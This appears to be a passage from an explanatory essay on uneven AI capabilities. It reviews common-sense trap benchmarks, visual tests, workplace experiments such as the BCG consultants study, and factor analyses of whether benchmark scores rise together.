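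*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this diagnosis with 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers meant to prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Sometimes a model noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took those cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

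So the models usually had the knowledge in those cases. But the follow-up covered only cases where a model had already noticed the problem, and these made up about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's failures. Models may know less about the traps they never noticed.

Even a right answer can mislead, because a model may reach it without accounting for the need to bring the car. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking to driving. A model that accounted for the need to bring the car would prefer driving at every distance. In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did when the errand was to get coffee. The need to bring the car only shifted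 preferences towards driving by a roughly constant amount across distances.

For six of the models, this push was too small to matter at short range, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at every distance. But it had only a weak preference for walking even when coffee was 10 metres away, so a small push was enough. Its right answer did not show that it had understood the question any better than the others. (R&D World, a magazine for researchers, cites an earlier result from this work, that the distance outweighed the goal of washing the car by a factor of 8.7 to 38. In the current version, another way of measuring the ratio gives 1.2 to 19, and Li and colleagues base their conclusions on the curves.)

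Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. If someone wants to wash their car, they should drive to the car wash, but if they only want to buy a gift card there, they can walk. The score for such pairs, called selectivity, is

selectivity = (how often the model chooses to drive when it must) − (how often it chooses to drive when it need not)

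where "drive" stands for whatever the more cautious option is. A model that always says "drive" gets a selectivity of zero, though it would get full marks on a test that contained only car-wash questions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was necessary and also 18% of the time when it was not. The people who checked the questions chose it 96.5% and 9.8% of the time.

Before showing these pairs to any model, Li and colleagues kept only those on which people agreed about the answers. Wu and colleagues instead kept traps that a strong model had failed, and rewrote many that it had spotted to make them harder. Four models took both tests. The right-hand column gives their accuracy averaged over the two halves of each pair.

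| | Traps that had defeated a model | Pairs chosen by human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 93.8% |

Selection explains only part of the difference. In the pairs, a model picks one of two options and would get 50% by guessing, while in the traps it has to object to a request that seems reasonable. Still, from the left-hand column alone, a reader would think that these models had almost no common sense, and from the right-hand column alone, that some of them were about as good as people, who scored 93.3%. (The human score is slightly inflated, because the same people's answers were used to decide which pairs to keep.) Wu and colleagues say that their benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

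The pairs did confirm one weakness. When the hidden requirement was that an object had to be at the destination, as with the car, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. The gap is narrow but real, and the questions were not selected because a model had failed them.

Newer results on the original question are patchy. In a later vote, Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, 36 of 49 models still answered "walk". Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered "drive" when Opper polled it separately, but that was a single answer. Both polls predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The question is also a worse test now because newer models' training data may include it and its answer.

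### Arithmetic with irrelevant details

An older group of failures involves school arithmetic. Researchers at Apple took word problems from a widely used benchmark and added details that don't affect the answer. Mitchell gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that subtracts them gets 185. All the models they tested did substantially worse with the added details.

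That work first appeared in 2024, so the models it describes are several generations old. They could do the sums, since they solved the original problems, but they were less reliable at deciding which numbers to use.

More recent tests suggest that the weakness has become narrower, though they did not repeat the Apple problems. As a check on their other results, Li and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to their questions, such as a remark that a couch had a light grey cover. The clauses changed the choices of the ten models they tested, in versions from July 2026, by at most about two percentage points. But Wu and colleagues found that models fell for more traps as the number of irrelevant figures increased. Irrelevant numbers that seem to call for a calculation can therefore still confuse good models, even though harmless descriptions may no longer affect them much.

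### Clock reading and other visual tasks

Failures on image tasks look least like lapses. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report includes results from ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. R&D World reports that the top model read 50.1% of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people.

A score of 50.1% is poor but far above chance. A clock can show 720 different times to the nearest minute, so a model that is right half the time has learned a good deal about reading clocks. The model might have a gap in its skill, reading half of the clocks correctly every time and failing on the rest, perhaps because they have unusual faces. Or it might have a very high rate of lapses, reading every clock correctly half of the time. Only testing it repeatedly on the same clocks would show which is true.

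The human score shows that people make mistakes too. If each person misread about one clock in ten at random, people would get four in a row right only 66% of the time. In reality, some people probably misread many clocks and others almost none. A model's consistency score is therefore hard to judge without a human consistency score on the same questions.

In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Because this is a share of the mistakes rather than an error rate, it depends partly on how many of the questions had pictures. A more informative finding by Kelly and colleagues is that letting models reason for longer before answering helped a lot with text and symbols but much less with images. Longer reasoning can help a model catch an arithmetic mistake, but it is of little use if the model has misread the picture.

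*Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report from October, describes a benchmark from Scale Labs and the startup Elorian with 522 questions about photographs and video clips. The questions cover things people judge at a glance, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of 25 current models, at 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%.

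Scale Labs analysed more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% of them to vision and 5% to faulty reasoning. In most of the vision errors, the model had missed a detail in the scene. Giving the models more computation for each answer did not solve the problem and sometimes made the results worse. Cropping the images to imitate how a person focuses on part of a scene helped very little.

Judging authority in a room is harder than counting mugs, and a low score on such questions does not mean that models cannot see. But the kind of lapses that account for the 3% the best models lost on Humanity's First Exam could not plausibly account for the loss of nearly half the marks here. Visual perception is therefore much more likely to be a weak skill than common sense about cars. But each score was taken at a single time, so these results cannot show whether visual perception has improved separately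 from the models' other skills.

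## Field experiments with knowledge workers

Benchmarks test a model by itself, but most people who use AI at work combine its answers with their own judgment. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which some workers get access to an AI model and others do the same task without one. The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from the best known of these experiments.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

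*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The working paper came out in September 2023 and the peer-reviewed version in March 2026. Some figures differ between the two versions.

Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to use it well. The consultants had reasons to try hard, because BCG told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

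About half of the consultants (385) had 90 minutes for 18 tasks in product development. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market or sport and plan its launch. The tasks included listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, and writing a press release and an inspirational memo to employees. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

| Product development | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
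|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Average quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

Across the two AI groups, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and got grades about 32% higher. An older figure of nearly 40% for quality comes from the working paper. Somers's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity* reports the working paper's gains as 38% and 42.5% for the two groups, while the journal version has 29.9% and 33.9%. The gain also depends on who grades the work and what they grade. When shoe design specialists graded all 18 tasks, the gains were 36% and 39%, but when they judged only the creativity of the first ten or so ideas, the gains were 12% and 14%.

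Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most from AI. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, 2026) reports that those in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the top half by 11%. Some of that difference would probably appear without AI, because people who do badly on one test partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next.

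The other 373 consultants worked on a business case about Kleding, a fictitious company with three brands. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. They had up to an hour to write a memo telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and only one answer was correct. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what its numbers meant. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed those details, so it tended to recommend the wrong brand.

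| Business case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the memo (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On average, access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. Fortune (2023) gives a larger figure, 23%, because it expresses the drop as a share of the accuracy of the group without AI. The consultants who had received training did worst, but this is weak evidence that training did harm, since a gap that large between the two AI groups would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

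The bottom row of the table complicates the picture. The people who graded coherence did not know which brand was right, and they preferred the memos written with AI. This held even for memos that recommended the wrong brand. After adjustment for differences between the consultants, wrong memos written with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong memos written without it. That would put them above the average *correct* memo from the group without AI, which scored 5.95. (Only about 20 people without AI chose the wrong brand, so the exact difference is uncertain.)

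### Why the consultants did not notice

If the consultants with GPT-4 had recognised that its recommendation was wrong, they could have ignored it and done about as well as the group without AI. Dell’Acqua told Somers that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. The shorter working times fit this explanation, though people might instead have saved time on the writing while thinking just as hard about the brands.

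GPT-4's answers also gave little sign of when they were wrong. According to Fortune, the researchers found in interviews after the experiment that GPT-4 could persuasively justify almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. People often judge a colleague's analysis partly by how well the colleague explains it, but this works poorly with a model whose explanations are persuasive even when its conclusions are wrong.

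However, nobody asked the consultants to predict which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. Each consultant also saw only one of the two sets of tasks, so nobody had to choose between using GPT-4 for the shoe task and working alone on the Kleding task. The drop in accuracy shows that many skilled people failed to catch one particular mistake, but not how well they would have sorted consulting tasks into those GPT-4 could do and those it could not.

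Other evidence suggests that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that the perceived and actual effects of AI on work sometimes contradict each other. A model that is very good overall can also be difficult to use well if its reliability varies between similar tasks, because its failures are harder to predict than its average performance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this situation mathematically.

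This difficulty can arise even if the model does not have separate skills. Anyone who judged the one-ability model described earlier by human standards would wrongly trust it to read a clock.

### What the drop in accuracy measures

The experiment compared people with AI to people without it, and had no group in which GPT-4 answered alone. As a result, the accuracy figures depend both on how good GPT-4 was and on how often people followed it. Suppose that a share f of the consultants adopted GPT-4's recommendation and that everyone else did as well as the group without AI. Then

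accuracy with AI = f × (GPT-4's own accuracy) + (1 − f) × 84.5%

Very different assumptions about GPT-4 fit the results equally well.

| If GPT-4 alone were right | Share who followed it, GPT-4 only | Share who followed it, GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16% | 29% |
| 30% of the time | 26% | 45% |
| 50% of the time | 40% | 71% |

GPT-4 may have always chosen the wrong brand, with most consultants resisting its advice, or it may have been right half the time, with most of the consultants who had training following it. The results don't show which happened, so they don't provide a score for GPT-4 that could go into a capability profile.

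The formula also shows that a task is "outside the frontier" in this experiment when the model is right less often than the person would have been, which means following the model lowers accuracy. A model that chose the right brand 80% of the time would still have made these consultants less accurate, though few people would say it lacked the skill. The same model would have helped beginners who were right only half the time.

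Other experiments confirm that AI's effect depends on the user as well as the tool, though not always in that direction. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment with law school exams in which AI helped the weakest students enormously but made the strongest ones do worse. In another they cite, with small businesses in Kenya, high performers benefited from AI advice and low performers did worse, perhaps because the high performers could tell which advice to follow.

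The two sets of tasks also used different measures of success. The shoe tasks had no right answer, so graders judged the quality of the work. The Kleding case had both a right answer and a memo, and GPT-4 made the answers worse but the memos better. The case would have looked like another success for AI if the researchers had graded only the memos, and GPT-4 might also have lowered accuracy on the shoe tasks if they had included a factual question with a trap in it. Dell’Acqua and colleagues defend the mixed measures because consulting firms judge work this way, though they acknowledge that subjective grades may be biased. Still, the split in results may partly reflect the difference between writing something good and getting something right, rather than the difference between shoes and brands. Consistent with this, earlier research found that people tend to gain more from AI when they create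 content than when they make decisions.

A claim about jaggedness also requires comparing how hard the tasks are for people. Senior BCG staff designed the two sets of tasks to be about equally complex, but the experiment did not measure their difficulty on a common scale. Without AI, people completed 82% of the shoe tasks, and 84.5% of people chose the right brand. The first figure measures completion and the second measures correctness, so they are not directly comparable.

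### One task chosen to defeat the model

The researchers and BCG wanted a case that consultants would excel at and GPT-4 would struggle with, and that nobody could solve by pasting the instructions into GPT-4. They adapted one of the cases BCG uses in job interviews, and tested both sets of tasks several times in advance to make sure each was within or beyond GPT-4's abilities as intended. GPT-4 might still have been able to solve the case with enough guidance from a person.

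Like the seed questions that Kelly and colleagues wrote for Humanity's First Exam, their benchmark of easy tasks, the Kleding case had to trip up a model before its designers would use it, so it cannot show how common such failures are. Eighteen tasks where GPT-4 helped and one where it did harm do not mean that it would help with 95% of consulting work, because the researchers chose both numbers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* calls the single task an inherent limitation. (A later study, in which workers rated AI output on thousands of job tasks, comes much closer to a sample of ordinary work.)

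The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. But the registration did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. The finding that GPT-4 lowered accuracy on this case is solid, but it is an interpretation to say that this one case represents a whole region of work beyond the frontier.

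According to the journal version, everyone with AI used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with the same settings, for both sets of tasks. This rules out one alternative explanation for the split. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that it may reflect two different AI models, one of which suited its tasks better.

### No known rerun with a newer model

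Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Kleding case with a later model. The version of GPT-4 used in the study was almost three years old when the peer-reviewed paper appeared. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, notes that researchers in early 2023 had no models with adjustable reasoning and no ready-made way to let a model use tools, both of which are now standard. It also warns that a result isn't wrong merely because it came from an old model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues could be right about how GPT-4 misled consultants, even though a current model might read the interviews correctly.

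A registered trial at Harvard Business School, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, may bring newer evidence. It compares ways of building AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) at a large company. The registration gives dates in February 2026, describes the trial as unconnected to any earlier one, and lists no results.

Benchmarks of AI working alone suggest that current agents can do a good deal of consulting analysis. In Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents*, the top agent averages 84.7%. This score is not comparable to the 84.5% of BCG's consultants who got the Kleding case right without help, because the benchmark gives partial credit. An agent that gets two of three required numbers right earns points even though it fails the task, so an agent could have a high average even if many of its memos contained a serious mistake.

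### Later experiments with several kinds of task

Of the later experiments, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides the most evidence about differences between tasks. Its participants were more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them from an online research platform, so they were not working at their own firms. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Merali designed the tasks to represent each profession, not to be difficult for a model. Some were analytical, such as interpreting a statistical test or writing a report. Others, which Merali calls agentic, required using tools, for example to build a project timeline in a spreadsheet and email it.

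Workers earned $15 for completing a task and could earn double that if experienced professionals gave the work a high grade. Earnings per minute therefore reflect both speed and quality.

| Average gain from AI | Analytical tasks | Tasks that required tools |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | $1.58 | $0.34 |
| Grade on a seven-point scale | 0.82 | 0.27 |

AI clearly helped with the analytical tasks. On the tasks that required tools, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. People using AI did not do worse on average at either kind of task, whereas those using GPT-4 did worse on the Kleding case.

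The results don't rule out some harm on the tasks that required tools. Calculating back from Merali's significance test, the true effect on earnings for those tasks could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $0.56 a minute to a gain of about $1.24. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is also modest, since the difference is only just statistically significant for earnings and is not significant for grades. Merali says the experiment may understate what the models could do, because participants used text-only chatbots with few tools. An AI that could have edited the spreadsheet itself might have helped more.

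Unlike the BCG experiment, a smaller one had the same people do two steps of one job. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, studied employees of IG, a British firm. The three groups were web analysts who regularly write articles for the company's website, marketing specialists who do related work, and data scientists and software developers whose work has nothing to do with writing (Fortune, 2026). Everyone first outlined an article and then wrote it, some with the firm's AI tools and some without.

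Without AI, the web analysts produced much better outlines than the other two groups. With AI, the difference essentially disappeared. For the article itself, *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* gives average scores with AI of 3.96 for web analysts and 3.92 for marketing specialists, but only 3.38 for technology specialists. Technology specialists without AI scored 3.42, so the tools made practically no difference to their scores.

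AI helped the technology specialists a lot with one step of the workflow and hardly at all with the next, but it did not make them noticeably worse at either, so the split between tasks was milder than BCG's. After interviewing participants, the researchers concluded that people gain less from AI when they are far from the knowledge a task requires. The limit therefore lay partly in the users, who may not have known which parts of a draft needed fixing. The groups were also small. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* reports 12 web analysts and 26 marketing specialists, and only some of each group had AI, so one or two unusually good articles could have moved an average noticeably.

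A much larger experiment found clear gains from AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, who worked on real product innovation problems with or without AI, and alone or with a colleague. Individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. The experiment found no split between tasks where AI helped and tasks where it hurt, but it was unlikely to find one because all of the work was product innovation. For the same reason, the results support BCG's findings about the shoe tasks but do not bear on the Kleding case.

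Across trials more broadly, ambiguity seems to limit AI's help more than complexity does. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reaches this conclusion, and finds that AI can improve both the speed and the quality of complex work. People gain most consistently on structured tasks, while their results on ambiguous ones depend on how they use the AI. This fits Kleding fairly well, because the arithmetic was routine and the hard part was realising that the interviews changed the meaning of the spreadsheet.

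The later experiments therefore support the claim that AI helps much more with some tasks than with others, but not the stronger claim that it commonly makes people worse at some tasks. That could be because newer models make fewer persuasive mistakes, or because these researchers did not look for a task the AI would fail. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing old and new models on the same tasks.

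### Uneven levels at one date

The BCG experiment is good evidence of uneven levels of capability. In mid-2023, the same model improved consultants' work on a new shoe and led some of them to choose the wrong brand in another task. The third step of the argument from jaggedness requires uneven progress, which an experiment with one model cannot show, because the next model might have improved at both sets of tasks or only at one. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* notes that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier.

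Repeating the experiment with successive models would help, but the results could still be misleading. For example, half the consultants might always follow the AI while the rest are still right 84.5% of the time.

| Model's own accuracy | Consultants' accuracy | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 12 points worse |
| 80% | 82% | 2 points worse |
| 95% | 90% | 5 points better |

Each model is better than the last, but an observer who checked only whether AI helped would see no change between the first two models and then a sudden crossing of the frontier. As with pass-or-fail tests, a model that was improving at everything could seem to have gained a single new skill.

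Users can also hide progress. Merali found that each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%, but better models did not raise the quality of people's finished work, even though the models' own output improved. Merali attributes this to people no longer improving their work once it seems good enough. A rerun of the Kleding case would therefore need a group in which each model wrote the memo alone, to show whether the models had improved even if the consultants' memos had not.

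## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together

Scores from many models on many benchmarks offer some evidence of whether skills improve together. If models that are good at mathematics are usually also good at coding and following instructions, those skills may have something in common. A model's mathematics score should be a poor guide to its other scores if the skills are separate.

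### Correlations between benchmarks

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not how far apart their scores are. In this invented example, five models take two tests, and 5 is the best rank.

| | Rank in mathematics | Rank in coding | Difference |
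|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Model E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With n models and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The same two models score highest on both tests, but the order of the other three changes.

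AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If coding and mathematics were unrelated skills, the second figure would be far lower than the first.

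Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, though, and the models' ages strongly affect how closely the rankings agree. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

### How much a single component explains

Principal component analysis looks at all the benchmarks at once instead of in pairs. It works as follows.

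1. Rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This is the first component.
3. Divide the variance of that sum by the total variance of all the benchmarks (with the squares of the weights adding up to 1). The result is the share of variance that the component explains.
4. Look for a second component in whatever the first one leaves unexplained, and so on.

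If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 12 benchmarks, the first principal component explains 8% of the variance in standardized scores if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 73% if every pair has a correlation of 0.7, and 100% if every pair has a correlation of 1. When all its weights are positive, this component is a kind of overall score, because a higher score on any benchmark raises it.

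Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explains about half the variance. The benchmarks that count most towards it, which range from graduate-level science questions to fixing software bugs, all have positive weights of similar size.

Other researchers have found that a single factor explains a larger share of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models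 and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. The newest of these analyses, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), found a share of 79.4% using a leaderboard from July 2026.

| | Models | Tests | Share of variance | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% | 0.73 |
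| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | not given |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 0.82 (on eight tests) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | 0.79 |
| People | many samples | varies | 40% to 60% | 0.45 to 0.50 |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. A principal component includes some of the variation specific to each test, while the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's analysis excludes it. By the formula above, 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73 would have a first component of about 75%, not 65.6%. The same average correlation also gives a larger share when there are fewer tests, which inflates Krakauer's 90%. Epoch's figure may be lower because its benchmarks are more varied, and include watching videos and operating a computer. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from similar models, so its figure is less certain than one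 from a complete table.

The average correlations are easier to compare, and on these tests they are clearly higher for AI models than for people, even though Karpathy called people's abilities highly correlated. A set of models can be jagged and still have a strong general factor. The invented Company C's models, for example, were always much better at mathematics than at puzzles but improved at both.

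### One ability, or many skills that developers pay for

Researchers usually check whether a component is real by running the same analysis on a table of random numbers of the same size. A component counts only if it is larger than what the random numbers produce. In Epoch AI's data, the first component passes easily, the second is borderline, and the rest look like noise.

The second component has positive weights on agentic tasks, such as office work and using an operating system, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. Greg Burnham, who did the analysis, showed it to a colleague, who recognised it as Claude. The five models that score highest on the component are all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so it is called "Claudiness".

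Epoch considers two explanations for the large first component:

- **Deep.** One underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. All a developer can do is raise that ability, and then the model gets better at everything.
- **Contingent.** Models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work.

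These are very different accounts of AI, but they can produce identical scores. In the deep case,

score on a test = (weight of the test) × ability + noise

In the contingent case,

score on a test = (weight of the test) × (effort spent on that skill) + noise

Now suppose that all developers divide their effort in the same way, for example with 30% going to coding and 20% to mathematics. The effort a developer spends on each skill is then a fixed share of its total effort, so the second equation becomes the first, with total effort in place of ability. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same correlations.

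Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Spearman thought that a general factor reflected something like mental energy. Krakauer contrasts this with Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory, in which each test draws on many small processes and scores correlate because the tests share some of those processes. A general factor can therefore appear without a single underlying ability.

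If the contingent account is right, a developer that concentrates on coding should get models that are unusually good at coding and not at much else, which would be impossible if the deep account were entirely right. Epoch therefore counts Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent account, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

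Claudiness is weak evidence, as Epoch says. The component barely stands out from noise, and the models at its two extremes are no newer than Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so it may not describe current models. A mixed account also fits: a strong shared ability could explain most of the variation in scores, and each developer's specialised training could explain some of the rest. Claudiness is evidence against the claim that only a single ability matters, but few people would defend that claim.

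Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unlike anything in the models' training data, and checking whether the models' scores on it follow the first component. If developers had never invested in that skill, only the deep account would predict a strong correlation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks qualify. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark. Experiments that train a model on one skill and measure its other skills avoid these problems.

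The second step of the argument from jaggedness concerns a single advance that raises many metrics at once, which the deep account predicts. If the contingent account is right, gains could still arrive together for years, but only because developers had paid for each of them. In that case, Epoch expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally for as long as growth and investment fund the work. A forecaster looking only at scores would see broad progress under either account, but should expect a funding shortage to narrow it only if the contingent account is right.

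### Later models beat earlier ones at almost everything

A high correlation does not even guarantee that gains arrive together. Suppose that a developer works on mathematics and coding in alternate years.

| Year | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 70 | 50 |

The two skills never improve in the same year, yet the correlation between their scores is 0.85, and the first principal component explains 93% of the variance. Any two skills that both end up much higher than they started will look closely related, even if they improve at different times.

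The same would happen with people if a psychologist tested everyone from toddlers to adults and ignored their ages. Twenty-year-olds would beat three-year-olds on every test, and the correlations would be very high. Human studies normally compare people of about the same age, so the correlations are higher for AI models partly because studies of AI mix old and new models.

One remedy is to remove the steady upward trend from each benchmark's scores and correlate the remainders, which measure how far each model is above or below the trend at that time. In the invented table, the remainders have a correlation of −1 because the two skills took turns improving, so whenever mathematics is ahead of its trend, coding is behind by the same proportion.

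Krakauer did this with real models on the five benchmarks. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. After Krakauer removed that trend, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Models that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too, which would not have happened if different skills had generally improved at different times.

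Zhu's data from 2026 show the same pattern. Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor, so much of that variation came from newer models outscoring older ones. In a model with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three explained together. Adjusting for release date lowered this share by 14.9 points, to about 60%, which was still much larger than the share of either other factor.

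As Zhu points out, newer models have better data, algorithms and training, so removing the trend also removes some real progress. If a single ability had risen steadily since 2019, the adjustment would discard much of the evidence for it. The adjusted correlations may therefore understate how closely skills are tied together, though the unadjusted ones probably overstate it.

Models released at the same time also differ in size. Companies often sell a large model alongside a small, cheap one, and the large one is usually better at most things. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) separated a general factor from abilities specific to each benchmark in more than 4,000 open models. The general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most benchmark-specific abilities hardly changed with size, though broad knowledge was an exception.

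Increasing a model's size therefore seems to be one way developers can raise many skills at once. This favours a version of the deep account, but the evidence is correlational, and developers may also train their larger models more carefully. Hardy and colleagues also found that some tuning practices were associated with higher scores on the ability specific to one benchmark and lower scores on the ability specific to another. Training experiments can examine this more directly.

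Many models on public leaderboards are near-copies of one another, because people download a model, adjust it slightly and upload the result. Counting each copy as a new model makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 for this reason. They got very similar results from two larger samples, so copies probably don't explain their general factor. Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings, so they amount to fewer than 96 independent models.

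Scores may also rise together because models share training material. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A developer that collects more text will get more history, chemistry and computer code, so its model could improve on all three without becoming better at reasoning. Ilić and Gignac also question whether models' scores reflect intelligence or mostly achievement, meaning what the models have learned. This distinction matters less for whether gains arrive together, since broad learning would also raise many scores, than for how models do on tasks that no training data covers.

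### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

Krakauer's title refers to a rise and a fall, and the fall appears when the models are split into four periods. In the last period, developers released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through many steps before answering. The four benchmarks cover general knowledge, school word problems, competition mathematics and short programs.

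| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the drop from 92% to 64% as a sign that models were specialising. If that is right, the drop would be some of the best evidence for the third step of the argument from jaggedness, because skills that had improved together would have begun to diverge.

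But the 64% comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. With four models and four tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated. Four models with a strong general factor could easily produce 64% too, so the figure is almost no evidence for or against one.

The drop could also happen without any specialisation. If a single ability causes all the correlation between four tests, and every correlation is 0.9, the first component explains 93% of the variance. If the models then become more alike, with a third of the spread in ability but the same random noise in each test, the correlations fall to 0.5 and the first component's share falls to 63%. These figures are almost exactly the same as Krakauer's.

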